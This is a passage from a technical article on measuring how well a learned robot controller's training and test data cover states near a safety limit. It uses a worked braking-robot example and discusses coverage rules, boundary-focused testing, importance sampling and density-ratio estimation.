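If one step in a million is critical, including the ordinary steps increases the variance of the gradient estimate at least a millionfold. The expected gradient also shrinks as critical steps become rarer. If critical steps become half as common but each carries the same information, keeping the same relative precision takes twice as much data when the algorithm ignores the ordinary steps and about four times as much when it includes them.

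The argument also assumes that the squared contributions are unrelated to whether a data point is critical. Liu and Feng (2024) defend this assumption in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, the published version of the argument, as roughly true at the start of training, when the weights are random. It is less plausible later. Once the braking robot drives well far from the wall, its ordinary steps may produce almost no gradient, so leaving them in would add little noise and the penalty would be much smaller than 1/ρ. The number of critical data points would still matter, because the gradient near the wall is estimated from them alone. The table counts these points, but the theorem treats data points as independent draws, and the six fast steps above are far from independent.

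The published version also says that the variance grows "exponentially with the rarity", where rarity is the negative base-10 logarithm of ρ. Each extra unit of rarity means that events are ten times less frequent and the variance is ten times larger, so the variance is only inversely proportional to the frequency of the events.

Liu and Feng's remarks on which data are critical are relevant to near-constraint states. They say a controller needs near-misses as well as crashes, since the gradient depends on comparing failures with successes. They also say that not every step of a crash belongs in the set, because a trajectory may be harmless until shortly before the end. For the braking robot, this is a reason to record successful hard stops along with the crashes.

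Later work has mostly built on the argument. The 2024 version reports that ordinary driving data can outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while standard rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. It presents the authors' own dense reinforcement learning, which trains only on safety-critical states, as a first response. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) extends the argument from cars to robots in general. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) applies it to learned models of the environment and adds that a model may not represent the dangerous outcome at all. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still lists the rarity of safety-critical data among the major obstacles to full self-driving and responds by generating dangerous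 scenarios in simulation.

### Data that reach the limit often

None of this shows that a particular robot has little training data near its limits. When an arm is taught to pick objects off a table, every demonstration brings the gripper within a few centimetres of the surface, so the data would be dense near the table but might include nothing near the edge of the arm's reach.

Simulated training can also produce many violations. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated arm to reach a goal among pillars, and a collision does not end the episode. The tip of the arm can pass through a pillar and still reach the goal, so the success rate stays near 100 per cent even for a controller that collides in 80 per cent of episodes. Rollouts from such a controller would contain many states at and beyond the limit, but few would show the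 arm turning away just in time. In some datasets for offline safe reinforcement learning, almost every trajectory also incurs a safety cost.

The sampling method affects the number of near-constraint states in the training data as much as the task does. *A Learning-Based Control Barrier Function for Car-Like Robots* (2024) trains a network to predict the safety margin between two vehicles, using about 70,000 states spread uniformly over relative positions and headings. The share of near-collision states in such a set depends on the geometry of the vehicles and the size of the sampled region, not on how anyone drives. The network's largest error was still 1.28 centimetres, or 16 per cent of the robot's width. The paper trains the driving controller separately and deliberately ignores collisions in that training. Counting near-collision states in the margin network's data would therefore not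 measure the controller's coverage, even though the same robot uses both.

### Setting a minimum for each cell

A table of counts does not say how many visits are enough. Yang and colleagues propose a rule for deciding this before any data are collected. A team divides the conditions in which the robot will work into cells. It gives each cell s a weight w_s, based on how often the robot will be in that cell and how bad a failure there would be, and a minimum number of independent episodes, n_min,s. The coverage score is the weighted fraction of cells that meet their minimum:

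score = Σ w_s · [n_s ≥ n_min,s] / Σ w_s,

where n_s is the number of independent episodes in the cell and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A separate gate passes only if every cell on a list of safety-critical cells meets its minimum. If the gate fails, the team cannot release the dataset, whatever the score.

The invented braking data show why the gate is separate from the score. Suppose the team uses four cells: ordinary driving with a weight of 5, slow driving within 10 centimetres of the limit with a weight of 3, and medium-speed and fast driving within 10 centimetres of the limit with a weight of 1 each. Every cell needs 300 episodes. Ordinary driving appears in all 1,000 runs and the slow cell in at least 350, so both pass. The medium cell has fewer than 20 and the fast cell has one. The score of 0.8 looks good, but the gate fails because the medium and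 fast cells fall short. Recording another 10,000 ordinary runs would change neither result. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that 100,000 daytime runs of a hospital robot through empty corridors do not cover a wet floor at night with a crowd and a wheelchair user.

Yang and colleagues offer the rule as a proposal, and their examples are hypothetical. The rule's weakest part is the minimum number of episodes per cell. They suggest deriving it from a confidence interval or from the rule of three, under which 300 failure-free episodes limit the failure rate to about 1 per cent. These methods are sound for choosing how many tests to run when measuring a failure rate, but they don't show how many examples a network needs to learn to brake in time, which could be far fewer or far more than 300. With a minimum of 300, the score also treats a cell with 299 episodes as empty, so a team should publish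 the counts alongside it. Yang and colleagues caution that adequate counts do not establish that the controller is safe.

Similar rules exist for test data. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a minimum number of tests in every chosen cell and, where feasible, at least one on each bin boundary, then adds tests in the high-risk cells. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a protocol for testing driving systems on slices of an existing dataset, weighted by risk. On a pedestrian-detection task, its risk-based selection found 98.5 per cent of the critical failures, compared with 34 per cent for random selection. The protocol keeps every result but marks slices with insufficient evidence. Training counts could mark cells the same way, because "insufficient" is harder to misread than a share of 0.0 per cent.

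In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, Steier (2025) advises a similar check before deploying a controller trained with offline reinforcement learning. If the data cover the relevant states poorly, he recommends estimating a range for the controller's performance and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

### Reaching a state once and visiting it often

Research on exploration, the part of reinforcement learning concerned with finding unfamiliar states, uses two other notions of coverage. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, describe one line of work that tries to spread visits evenly over the states, and another that tries to be able to reach every state that can be reached, without saying how often. The usual measure of evenness is the entropy of the visitation distribution,

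H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of steps in each cell. It is highest when all the cells have equal shares.

The fraction of cells visited and the entropy of the visits can each mislead about how well a log covers states near a safety limit. Suppose there are ten cells, two of them next to the limit, and the log has 10,000 steps. If 9,991 steps fall in one cell away from the limit and one step falls in each of the other nine, the log covers every cell but has only one step in each near-limit cell. Its entropy is about 0.01 bits out of a possible 3.32. If the steps are instead spread evenly over the eight cells away from the limit, the entropy is 3 bits, 90 per cent of the maximum, but the log has no near-limit data. Entropy averages over all the cells, so it does not show which ones are empty.

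Yang, Mustafin and colleagues also describe a way to count visits when a robot's state has too many variables for a table. They rescale the variables so that one distance measure works for all of them, then store the number of entries within a fixed radius of each buffer entry. When a new step arrives, the algorithm counts its neighbours and adds one to each neighbour's total, so looking up a count later takes almost no time. They use the counts to choose rarely visited goals for exploration, but the same counts could measure how isolated each near-constraint step in a buffer is. That measure should include only neighbours from other episodes. Otherwise, if a robot sat beside a wall for a minute and logged 20 readings a second, each of its 1,200 nearly identical steps would have more than a thousand neighbours.

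## Building a test that concentrates on near-constraint states

The usual way to test a controller is to run it many times from ordinary starting conditions and count the failures. This nominal test tends to have the same gap as the training data, because a robot that rarely comes near a limit in normal use will also rarely come near it in the test.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a robot's episodes enter the near-constraint band and that the robot breaks the constraint in 12 per cent of those. Then 0.12 per cent of all episodes end in a violation, or about one in 830. The chance that 1,000 nominal episodes show none is

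(1 − 0.0012)^1000 ≈ 0.30.

An engineer would therefore have a three in ten chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 episodes from a controller that fails on about one in eight approaches to the limit. Comparing two controllers is even harder. If retraining halved the failure rate in the band to 6 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would rise only to 55 per cent, so a run without failures would barely help the engineer distinguish the two versions.

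Suppose that every episode starts in the band and that the controller still fails in 12 per cent of them. Twenty-five episodes give a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation, and 1,000 episodes give about 120. Choosing the starting states is the difficult part. An engineer can sample them from the band, make successful runs gradually harder until the controller fails, or use a coarse set of runs to decide where to concentrate a denser set.

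### Starting the robot inside the band

The most direct design reuses the cells from the training count. For the braking robot, an engineer picks a cell, say margins of 0 to 5 centimetres at speeds above 1.5 m/s, and draws a margin h and a speed v at random from it. The margin formula gives the starting distance, which is 1.05 metres for a speed of 2 m/s and a margin of 5 centimetres. The engineer sets the simulated robot to that state and runs the learned controller, recording every step until the robot stops or hits the wall. With 100 starts in each of the nine cells, the test takes 900 episodes. If a cell has no collisions in 100 episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its failure rate.

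A real robot has to be driven to a test state, such as 1.05 metres from a wall at 2 m/s. *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) presents a way to steer simulated systems, including a car and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, toward chosen states. The method fits an approximate model to recorded runs and draws a target from a part of the state space that earlier runs seldom visited. It then uses model predictive control, which plans commands by optimising over the model's predictions, to bring the system as close to the target as possible. Each run updates the record of visited states, so later targets fall elsewhere.

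Sheikhi and Bak's coverage score rises less when a new state is close to one already covered. Two states far apart score 2.0, and adding a third close to one of them raises the score only to about 2.6. The same rule would suit a boundary-focused test, where an engineer learns much less from 50 starts at almost the same speed and margin than from 50 different ones. Sheikhi and Bak try to cover the whole state space, so an engineer using their method for this test would restrict the targets to the near-constraint band and switch to the learned controller when the robot reaches a target. On real hardware, a foam wall would let the robot fail without damage.

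### Making successful runs harder until they fail

Sampling from the band treats every part of a cell alike, whereas a search can look for the point where a particular controller starts to fail. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, built GenBo, which does this for neural networks that steer a simulated car. It changes only the car's position, heading and speed, keeping the track and weather fixed.

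GenBo takes a starting state from a run in which an autopilot drove down the middle of the lane, and pairs it with a slightly harder state, one that is further from the centre, faster, or angled further from the direction of the road. The two states may differ by at most 40 centimetres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. The simulator runs the network from both. If the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds each time, GenBo makes the pair harder up to three times before running it again. If the network then fails from both states, GenBo does a binary search through the sequence for a pair where the network succeeds from one state and fails from the other. If the network still succeeds from both, GenBo continues from that pair.

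Two runs from the same state can end differently because the timing of the camera images varies slightly. Biagiola and Tonella therefore run each pair three more times and keep it if the results split in at least two of them. They later repeat each pair ten times and keep any pair that splits even once, which is a lenient rule.

The GenBo experiments used four networks at different stages of training. All four could drive two laps from a normal start without leaving the lane, so they would have passed a nominal test on this track. In searches of about 400 simulated runs each, GenBo found an average of 10.7 pairs for the least trained network and 5.9 for the best trained. In one pair with identical position and heading, the best trained network kept its lane at 24 km/h but lost control at 27 km/h.

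A controller may start to fail outside the near-constraint band. Suppose the braking robot's controller always reacts a tenth of a second late. At 2 m/s the robot travels 20 centimetres during the delay, so a search at that speed would settle near a margin of 20 centimetres and collect few states at 5 centimetres, where the controller fails every time. For a better controller, the search would settle closer to zero. GenBo's output is therefore a good guide to how wide the band should be, if the engineer computes the margin of every state it finds, but a poor way to measure how often a controller fails within a band chosen beforehand.

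### A coarse search followed by dense sampling

Failures also depend on things outside the robot's state, such as the weight of an object or the grip of the floor. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) searched over eight such quantities for robot arms that pick up and put down an object, including the object's mass, size and friction, the error in the arm's joint positions, and the number of obstacles.

In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 simulated episodes on each of two arms, sampling continuous quantities such as mass and friction by Latin hypercube, which cuts each range into as many slices as there are samples and draws once from each slice. Kim then divided each range into ten bins and kept those in which the arm succeeded 30 to 70 per cent of the time. In the second stage, Kim ran another 10,000 episodes on one of the arms, a Franka Panda, with every continuous quantity in a kept bin. Kim used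 objects that were both slippery and heavy in 30 per cent of these episodes, because success fell most steeply there.

With the same controller, the Franka succeeded in 33.3 per cent of its first-stage episodes and 63.9 per cent of its second-stage ones. A model that predicts failure from the eight quantities ranked failures above successes somewhat better with the extra data, and its score rose from 0.754 to 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kim also fitted a curve for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time. The curve gives a friction coefficient of 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object, although the second figure is 0.62 in the accompanying text.

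The method for finding the boundary is crude because the success rate in each bin is an average over all the other quantities. A combination of bins with middling success rates for all five continuous quantities can therefore still be very easy or very hard. This may explain why Kim reports 31.1 per cent coverage of the transition zone in the second stage, when uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges should have given about 40 per cent.

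Adapting the design to a safety constraint would require two changes. Only 20.4 per cent of the Franka's failures over the two stages were collisions, and the rest were timeouts, dropped objects and missed grasps. The runs should therefore record the constraint margin as well as the outcome. The 30 to 70 per cent range may also be too narrow when violations are rarer. A controller that violates a constraint in 12 per cent of difficult cases overall might exceed 30 per cent in only a few bins, so keeping every bin with a violation rate of, say, 2 to 50 per cent would cover more of the transition.

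The arm in this search followed a scripted program. When Kim ran seven vision-language-action models on a separate set of 68 scenarios, all seven failed every time, including in the 20 ordinary scenarios. One of them, GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65 per cent of episodes on a benchmark in a different simulator, after further training for that benchmark. A controller that fails everywhere has no failure boundary, so more boundary sampling would have revealed nothing. A boundary-focused test should therefore include some ordinary starts in the same simulator. If the controller fails those too, closeness to a limit is not the main problem.

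### Which starts to accept

An engineer who picks starting states near a limit can easily pick impossible ones. A starting state is useful only if the robot could physically be in it and some controller could recover from it. The engineer should also finalize the list of starting states before comparing any controllers.

Simulators accept states that cannot exist, such as a gripper overlapping a table. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for how well a robot arm recovers from its own failures. They let each simulated scene stand for two seconds before the controller took over, and removed 2,559 of 11,190 runs (23 per cent) because something in the scene was unstable. They also discarded failed runs in which objects had overlapped by more than 2 millimetres at the start or had been thrown out of place. These were ordinary starting positions, so starts that deliberately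 place a gripper close to an obstacle will probably fail such checks more often.

Separate limits on each variable are a weaker check. GenBo accepts a state if the car's centre is within the lane, its speed is at most 30 km/h and its heading is within 20 degrees of the road. Biagiola and Tonella argue that these conditions keep the search to reachable states. But a car with its centre at the edge of the lane, travelling at 30 km/h and pointing 20 degrees outward, meets all three conditions and will be 14 centimetres outside the lane a twentieth of a second later, whatever the steering command.

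A controller restarted mid-task may also lack information it would normally have. When Li and colleagues restart a run from a recorded state, they restore the exact positions and speeds and rebuild the internal state of the gripper's controller from the preceding actions. They also clear the policy's stored images and queue of planned actions so that every controller starts fresh. This makes the comparison fair, but in a real run the controller would reach that state with those images and planned actions still in memory.

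To check that a start is recoverable, the engineer runs a reference controller from it. For the braking robot, full braking is the best possible recovery, so one run shows whether the start is recoverable. On other tasks, the reference is only the best controller available, such as a human operator or an autopilot with perfect information. The start is recoverable if the reference succeeds, but if it fails, a better controller might still have succeeded. The engineer should therefore report the failed starts separately instead of deleting them.

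Biagiola and Tonella put their autopilot in the states from which the networks had failed. It recovered in 99 to 100 per cent of attempts for three of the networks and 89 per cent for the best-trained one. Most of the failures were therefore due to the networks rather than to unrecoverable states, but the states where the best-trained network failed were closer to the limit of what the autopilot could handle. In *FailPoint-X*, a human operator took over partway through the robot's failures and completed the task in 88.8 per cent of attempts. The operator did this only for the failures that Li and colleagues used for training, so the recoverability of the 384 failures they kept for the test is inferred from similar cases.

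The choice of starting states can decide which controller looks better. GenBo is designed to find starting states from which a given network fails about half the time. The third and fourth networks in the experiment were about equally good, yet the fourth recovered from 62 per cent of the states where the third had failed, and the third recovered from 54 per cent of the states where the fourth had failed. A test built only from one network's failures would have made the other look far better. The remedy is to pool the states found for every controller in the comparison, or to use states chosen without running any of them.

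Li and colleagues did the latter for their test of ordinary task performance. They drew 500 starting positions, applied a validity check that did not depend on any of the controllers, and fixed the 437 that passed before they evaluated anything. Every controller then ran from the same 437. The simulated physics still broke down in 58 of the original controller's runs, and they counted these as failures.

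They were less strict about episode length. They had planned a limit slightly longer than the average demonstration, but after seeing some of the results they adopted a limit of 1,200 steps and reported results for both. At 1,200 steps, a controller trained on a mixture of recoveries and ordinary demonstrations succeeded 13.5 percentage points more often than one trained on recoveries alone. At the planned limit, the gap was 2.3 points. Episode length also matters in a braking test, because a robot that creeps toward the wall may collide only after a short episode has ended, so it should be fixed in advance, along with the starting states.

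### States the controller reaches by itself

A valid starting state can still be unlike the situations the controller gets into. Suppose a warehouse robot enters the band mostly in front of a glass door, because its sensor sees through the glass and overestimates the distance to the door. A designer who samples distances and speeds in front of a brick wall reproduces the margins but not the sensor error, so the controller may brake in time in the test and still hit the door.

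In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots with a separate recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region. The recovery policy learned to stand up and stabilise the robot from heavily randomised starting positions, but during the main training it starts wherever the walking policy has just left the region. On a four-legged model called Ant, 8.7 per cent of these takeovers ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on another model, HalfCheetah. Where the robot leaves the region depends on what the walking policy was doing, so a success rate from randomised positions would not have shown how the recovery policy copes with these exits.

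The 8.7 per cent does not isolate the effect of the starting states. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that Ant's recovery policy was weaker to begin with, partly because its training penalised large commands. To separate the two causes, they would need to run the same recovery policy from both kinds of start. An engineer can do this for a learned controller by sampling half the starts from the band and the other half from the controller's own logged runs, then comparing failure rates within each cell.

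Collecting a controller's own near-constraint states takes many runs. *FailPoint-X* tests every controller from failures that the original controller produced without interference, and in one task at its easiest level 990 runs gave only 24 failures. If 1 per cent of episodes enter the band, collecting 100 entry states takes about 10,000 episodes. The engineer can get more test runs by restarting from each state several times, as Li and colleagues do with three random seeds per state, although repeats from one state are less informative than runs from different states. A retrained controller will enter the band in new places, so the engineer has to collect its entry states again.

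A safety filter or recovery policy changes which states the robot reaches. Daneshmand and colleagues can count how often the recovery policy is in control during training, but not how often the walking policy would be outside the safe region if it ran alone, because it never runs alone. They assume that the recovery policy will stay active in deployment. If a robot will run with a filter in the warehouse, its entry states should come from runs with the filter on.

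### Converting the test result into a deployment rate

A boundary-focused test produces a failure rate that depends on how the engineer chose the starting states. Kim's arm succeeded in 33.3 per cent of one set of runs and 63.9 per cent of another, and neither figure predicts its success rate in a factory. Importance sampling converts such a figure into an estimate for real use by weighting each run according to how common its starting state is in real use relative to the test.

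For a test with n episodes, the conversion is

deployment violation rate = P(enter the band) × (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ.

Here yᵢ is 1 if episode i broke the constraint and 0 if it did not. The weight wᵢ is the share of real entries into the band that fall in that episode's cell, divided by the share of test starts in the same cell. The table uses invented figures for the braking robot, with 100 test episodes in each speed range.

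| Speed at entry | Violations in 100 test episodes | Share of test starts | Share of real entries | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m/s | 2 | 33.3% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 15 | 33.3% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Above 1.5 m/s | 50 | 33.3% | 10% | 0.3 |

The raw failure rate is 67 out of 300, or 22 per cent. The weighted rate is (2 × 1.5 + 15 × 1.2 + 50 × 0.3) / 300, or 12 per cent. If 1 per cent of episodes enter the band, the deployment failure rate is 0.12 per cent, as in the example at the start of this section. In a busier warehouse where 50 per cent of entries were fast, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent slow, the same test results would give a failure rate of 30 per cent in the band and, with the same 1 per cent entry rate, 0.30 per cent overall.

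The conversion needs a record of the states in which deployed episodes enter the band, taken from the first reading inside it. Later readings depend on what the controller did after entering, and logging every step in the band would over-count slow approaches, which stay there longer. Tests should also start from entry states. If most real entries have a margin of 8 or 9 centimetres, a test that starts at 2 centimetres skips the part of the approach in which the controller could have braked.

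Entries are easier to collect than violations because they are about eight times as common in this example and the robot does not have to crash. But a trial of 1,000 ordinary episodes would still give only about ten. With ten entries, the 95 per cent interval for the entry rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, and that uncertainty alone puts the deployment failure rate between 0.06 and 0.22 per cent. The mix of speeds is even less certain. If one of the ten entries was fast, the true share of fast entries could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. If it were 40 per cent, with the other speeds in the same proportions as before, the failure rate in the band would be about 25 per cent instead of 12. By comparison, the 300 test episodes contribute a standard error of only about 1.7 percentage points. Once the test has a few hundred episodes, logging more real entries improves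 the estimate far more than adding test runs.

Weights cannot make up for missing starts. If robots sometimes enter the band while reversing and the test has no reversing starts, the formula leaves out every violation that follows such an entry. A cell with very few test starts is a milder problem. If 40 per cent of real entries fell in a cell with only two of the 300 test episodes, each would have a weight of 60, and one collision would add 20 percentage points to the estimated failure rate in the band.

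The engineer also has to know how the test chose its starts. The calculation is simple if the test samples a fixed number of starts per cell. Kim's second stage would also allow it, at least within the ranges it sampled, because the sampling rule is explicit. *FailPoint-X* has a quota of eight failures per task and difficulty level, however common failures were at that level, so its failures would need weights based on how often each one occurs. GenBo's pairs have no usable weights because the search moves toward failure and nobody knows how likely it was to find any given state.

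## Estimating the visitation ratio between training and test

The visitation ratio of a set of states is its share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. A ratio of 100 means that the set is a hundred times as frequent in the test as in training. The ratio is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on how the engineer designed the test and how many separate episodes produced the training count.

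### The ratio for a set of states

Suppose the braking robot trained for 1,000,000 steps, in 5,000 episodes of 200 steps each. It spent 2,000 steps in the near-constraint band, spread over 100 episodes, and only 20 of those steps were above 1.5 m/s. All 20 came from one episode, a hard stop from about 3.5 m/s. The boundary-focused test has 20,000 steps. Of these, 6,000 are in the band, and 2,000 of those are above 1.5 m/s.

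| Set of states | Training steps | Training share | Test steps | Test share | Visitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole band | 2,000 | 0.2% | 6,000 | 30% | 150 |
| Band, above 1.5 m/s | 20 | 0.002% | 2,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Band, 1.5 m/s or slower | 1,980 | 0.198% | 4,000 | 20% | 101 |
| Outside the band | 998,000 | 99.8% | 14,000 | 70% | 0.70 |

The ratio for the fast cell is the product of two numbers:

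5,000 = 150 × 33.3.

The band ratio is 150. The mix ratio, which compares the kinds of states inside the band, is 33.3, because fast steps make up a third of the test's band steps but only 1 per cent of the training data's.

The engineer sets the band ratio by choosing how many test episodes start near the limit. Adding 40,000 steps of ordinary driving to the test would reduce the band ratio from 150 to 50 and the fast-cell ratio from 5,000 to about 1,670, without changing the controller, the training data, the 2,000 fast test steps or the mix ratio. A large band ratio therefore mostly confirms that the test concentrated on the band, as intended. The mix ratio shows which band states the training data lack.

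If the engineer picked the starting speeds, the mix ratio also reflects that choice, so logs from real use provide a better comparison. If 10 per cent of real entries into the band are fast, compared with 1 per cent in training, the mix ratio for real use is 10.

An engineer should report both numbers together with the raw training counts, because the ratio does not depend on the amount of data. A log a thousand times larger with the same proportions would have the same ratio of 5,000, but it would contain 20,000 fast steps from 1,000 separate hard stops, which might be plenty to learn from.

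The uncertainty should be calculated from episodes, not individual steps, because the 20 fast steps belong to one event. With one event observed, a 95 per cent interval for the expected number of such events in 5,000 episodes runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If every such event adds 20 steps, the fast-cell ratio could lie between about 900 and 200,000. The band ratio is based on 100 episodes, so its interval is much narrower, at about 120 to 185. Both intervals ignore the uncertainty in the test share, which is small because the engineer controls the starts. Resampling whole episodes is unreliable for the fast cell, as for any nearly empty cell.

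### The ratio at a single state

Cells treat all the states inside them alike. To compare test and training at one exact state, an analyst needs probability densities instead of shares. The density at x is the share of a very small cell around x divided by the cell's size. The density ratio is

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x),

where p_test and p_train are the two densities. The size of the cell cancels, so the ratio is the same whether the log records speed in metres per second or kilometres per hour. It does change if the analyst adds a variable such as floor friction.

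The ratio for a set of states equals the average of w over the training states in that set, so w must average 1 over all the training data. In the table, the band contributes 0.002 × 150 = 0.3 and the remaining states contribute 0.998 × 0.70 = 0.7.

This lets the analyst check any estimate of w by averaging it over training episodes not used to fit it. The check is rough when most of the data in a cell come from one episode. If the analyst holds out a tenth of the training episodes, even a perfect estimate averages 0.9 when the fast episode is not among them and 1.9 when it is.

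### Training a classifier

A classifier can estimate w without any cells. The analyst pools the training and test states, labels each one by its source, and trains a network to output D(x), the probability that state x came from the test. With n_train training states and n_test test states in the pool, the best possible classifier outputs

D(x) = n_test p_test(x) / [n_test p_test(x) + n_train p_train(x)].

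Dividing D(x) by 1 − D(x) removes the denominator and leaves (n_test / n_train) × w(x). Rearranging gives

w(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)) × (n_train / n_test).

In the fast cell, 2,000 of the 2,020 pooled states came from the test, so D should be 0.990. The odds D/(1 − D) are then 100. Multiplying by 1,000,000/20,000 = 50 gives 5,000, the same ratio as counting gives.

*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) traces many modern methods to earlier work by Gutmann and Hyvärinen, who estimated density ratios by classifying samples. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) uses a classifier to compare the states that an image generator's sampling process visits with the states it ought to visit. The method retrains the classifier after each update to the sampling policy, because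 the update changes which states the process visits. A robot engineer would have to do the same after retraining a controller.

For the braking data, accuracy is a poor measure of the classifier's quality, because a classifier that labels every state "training" is right 98 per cent of the time. Balancing the pool by keeping a random 20,000 of the training steps would leave an average of less than 0.5 fast steps, so it is better to keep all the training steps and correct for the imbalance with the factor of 50. The steps used to train the classifier and those used to check it should come from different episodes, because otherwise the network can recognise near-copies of steps it has already seen.

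### When the two sets barely overlap

When the ratio is large, D is very close to 1, where small changes in D cause large changes in the estimate. At D = 0.990 the ratio is about 5,000, and at D = 0.999 it is about 50,000, yet the two values give almost the same training loss. Classifiers usually minimise the sum of −log(probability assigned to the correct label). Using 0.999 in the fast cell instead of the correct 0.990 raises that sum by about 28, which is less than 0.00003 per state over the 1,020,000 pooled states. Changes in the classifier's output elsewhere in the state space can easily outweigh this increase.

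The problem gets worse if the analyst holds out the only fast training episode for validation. The classifier's data in the fast cell then consists only of test states, so the classifier can always reduce its objective by moving D closer to 1 there. The final value of D depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights, so the estimated ratio mostly reflects those settings.

Amalanshu and colleagues call this the density chasm. When two distributions differ greatly, a classifier can separate the samples well even though its ratios are badly wrong. The usual remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two and estimate a smaller ratio for each link. Three links with a ratio of about 17 each multiply to about 5,000. For the braking robot, the intermediate datasets could come from tests that start with gradually smaller margins.

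A chain makes each classifier's task easier, but it doesn't create training data in the thin region. Amalanshu and colleagues also prove limits that hold however the ratio is estimated. They consider the average of log w over samples from some third distribution, which could be the states met in real use. Any method whose confidence intervals are valid for every such distribution must usually give an interval at least as wide as

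KL(deployment ‖ test) + KL(deployment ‖ training) − 2 log N,

where N is the number of deployment samples. Each KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the log of their density ratio. For 95 per cent intervals, "usually" means with probability at least 60 per cent.

This limit probably does not matter for a state with two variables. The divergence of the test from the training data, computed over the rows of the table, is about 1.5, while 2 log N is about 14 with 1,000 samples. A state that includes camera images could have a far larger divergence, and collecting more samples would then help only slowly, because the limit falls with the logarithm of N. They suggest including samples from the third distribution when training the estimator, which reduced the error in some of their benchmarks. A robot engineer could do this by adding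 logged states from real use.

### Bins and nearest neighbours

The table uses binning. Anyone can check the counts, and the episode-level limits apply directly, but a cell can hide variation in the ratio. A robot that brakes fully keeps the same margin, so the 20 fast training steps all lie at one value of h, say 9 centimetres. If the 2,000 fast test steps are spread evenly over margins from 0 to 10 centimetres, splitting the cell at 5 centimetres gives a ratio of 2,500 in the outer half and an infinite ratio in the inner half. Smaller cells reveal the gap but soon contain too few steps to give a stable ratio.

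A nearest-neighbour estimate replaces fixed cells with a region around each test state. The analyst expands a ball around the state until it contains k training states, counts the m test states in the same ball, and computes

w ≈ (m / n_test) / (k / n_train).

The ball is small where the training data are dense and large where they are sparse, so the estimate is never infinite. But it tends to be too low where coverage is worst. With k = 50, a ball around a fast state must extend past the 20 fast training steps into the slower ones. If it contains 2,300 test steps, the estimate is 2,300 instead of 5,000. The k training states should also come from k different episodes, which makes the ball even larger.

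The result depends on how the analyst scales the variables, because a distance that combines margin and speed requires deciding how many centimetres count the same as one metre per second. It also becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows, since distances to the nearest and farthest states become more alike. For the braking robot, the distance itself can be more useful than the ratio. A test state at 2.5 m/s with 2 centimetres to spare might have its closest training example at the same speed with 9 centimetres to spare. The training data would then have no examples at that speed with margins between 2 and 9 centimetres.

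When two or three variables describe the danger, bins are the best choice for the reported figure. A classifier becomes more useful as variables are added, and it can rank test states by how unlike the training data they are. Its estimate for a cell should be compared with the count wherever one exists. If the classifier gives a ratio of 50,000 for the fast cell, the 20 recorded steps are enough to show that it is badly calibrated there, provided the density is fairly even across the cell.

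### Estimating visits without running the controller

All of these methods need recorded steps from the test. An engineer who has only a log from an old controller can use an occupancy ratio to estimate, before running a new controller, how often it would visit the band. The ratio is the new controller's visitation distribution over state-action pairs divided by the log's distribution over the same pairs.

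The older approach reweights whole trajectories. For each step, it divides the probability that the new controller would choose the recorded action by the probability that the old one would, then multiplies these ratios together to get the trajectory's weight. If the new controller brakes with probability 0.9 where the old one braked with probability 0.3, 20 braking steps multiply a trajectory's weight by 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, so a few trajectories dominate the estimate.

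The DICE family of methods, which began with DualDICE in 2019 and added GenDICE and GradientDICE in 2020, avoids these products. The methods estimate the ratio for individual state-action pairs from the balance condition that visits to a pair must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other pairs. They train one network to estimate the ratio and a second, called a critic, to find functions of the state for which the balance fails. According to *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026), the guarantees for this kind of method require a critic flexible enough to detect the errors that the ratio network can make.

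Their own method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, has no critic. It discounts visits, so the visit at step t counts for γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. This is equivalent to stopping each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and recording where it stops. The algorithm first gives every logged step a weight of 1. It passes each step's weight, multiplied by γ, to the recorded next state and the action the new controller would take there. The starting states receive the remaining 1 − γ. It then fits a model of the ratio between this weighted collection and the log, uses the fitted ratios as the new weights, and repeats.

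The weights settle over repeated rounds in a version of the braking robot with only two groups of states, in the band and outside it. In the log, 0.2 per cent of steps are in the band. Suppose that the new controller would enter the band on 1 per cent of the steps outside it and leave on 20 per cent of the steps inside it, and that γ is 0.99. The band's estimated ratio starts at 1 and rises to 5.7 after one round, 9.4 after two and 12.3 after three. After 20 rounds it is within 1 per cent of its final value of 22.7, which corresponds to a band share of 4.5 per cent.

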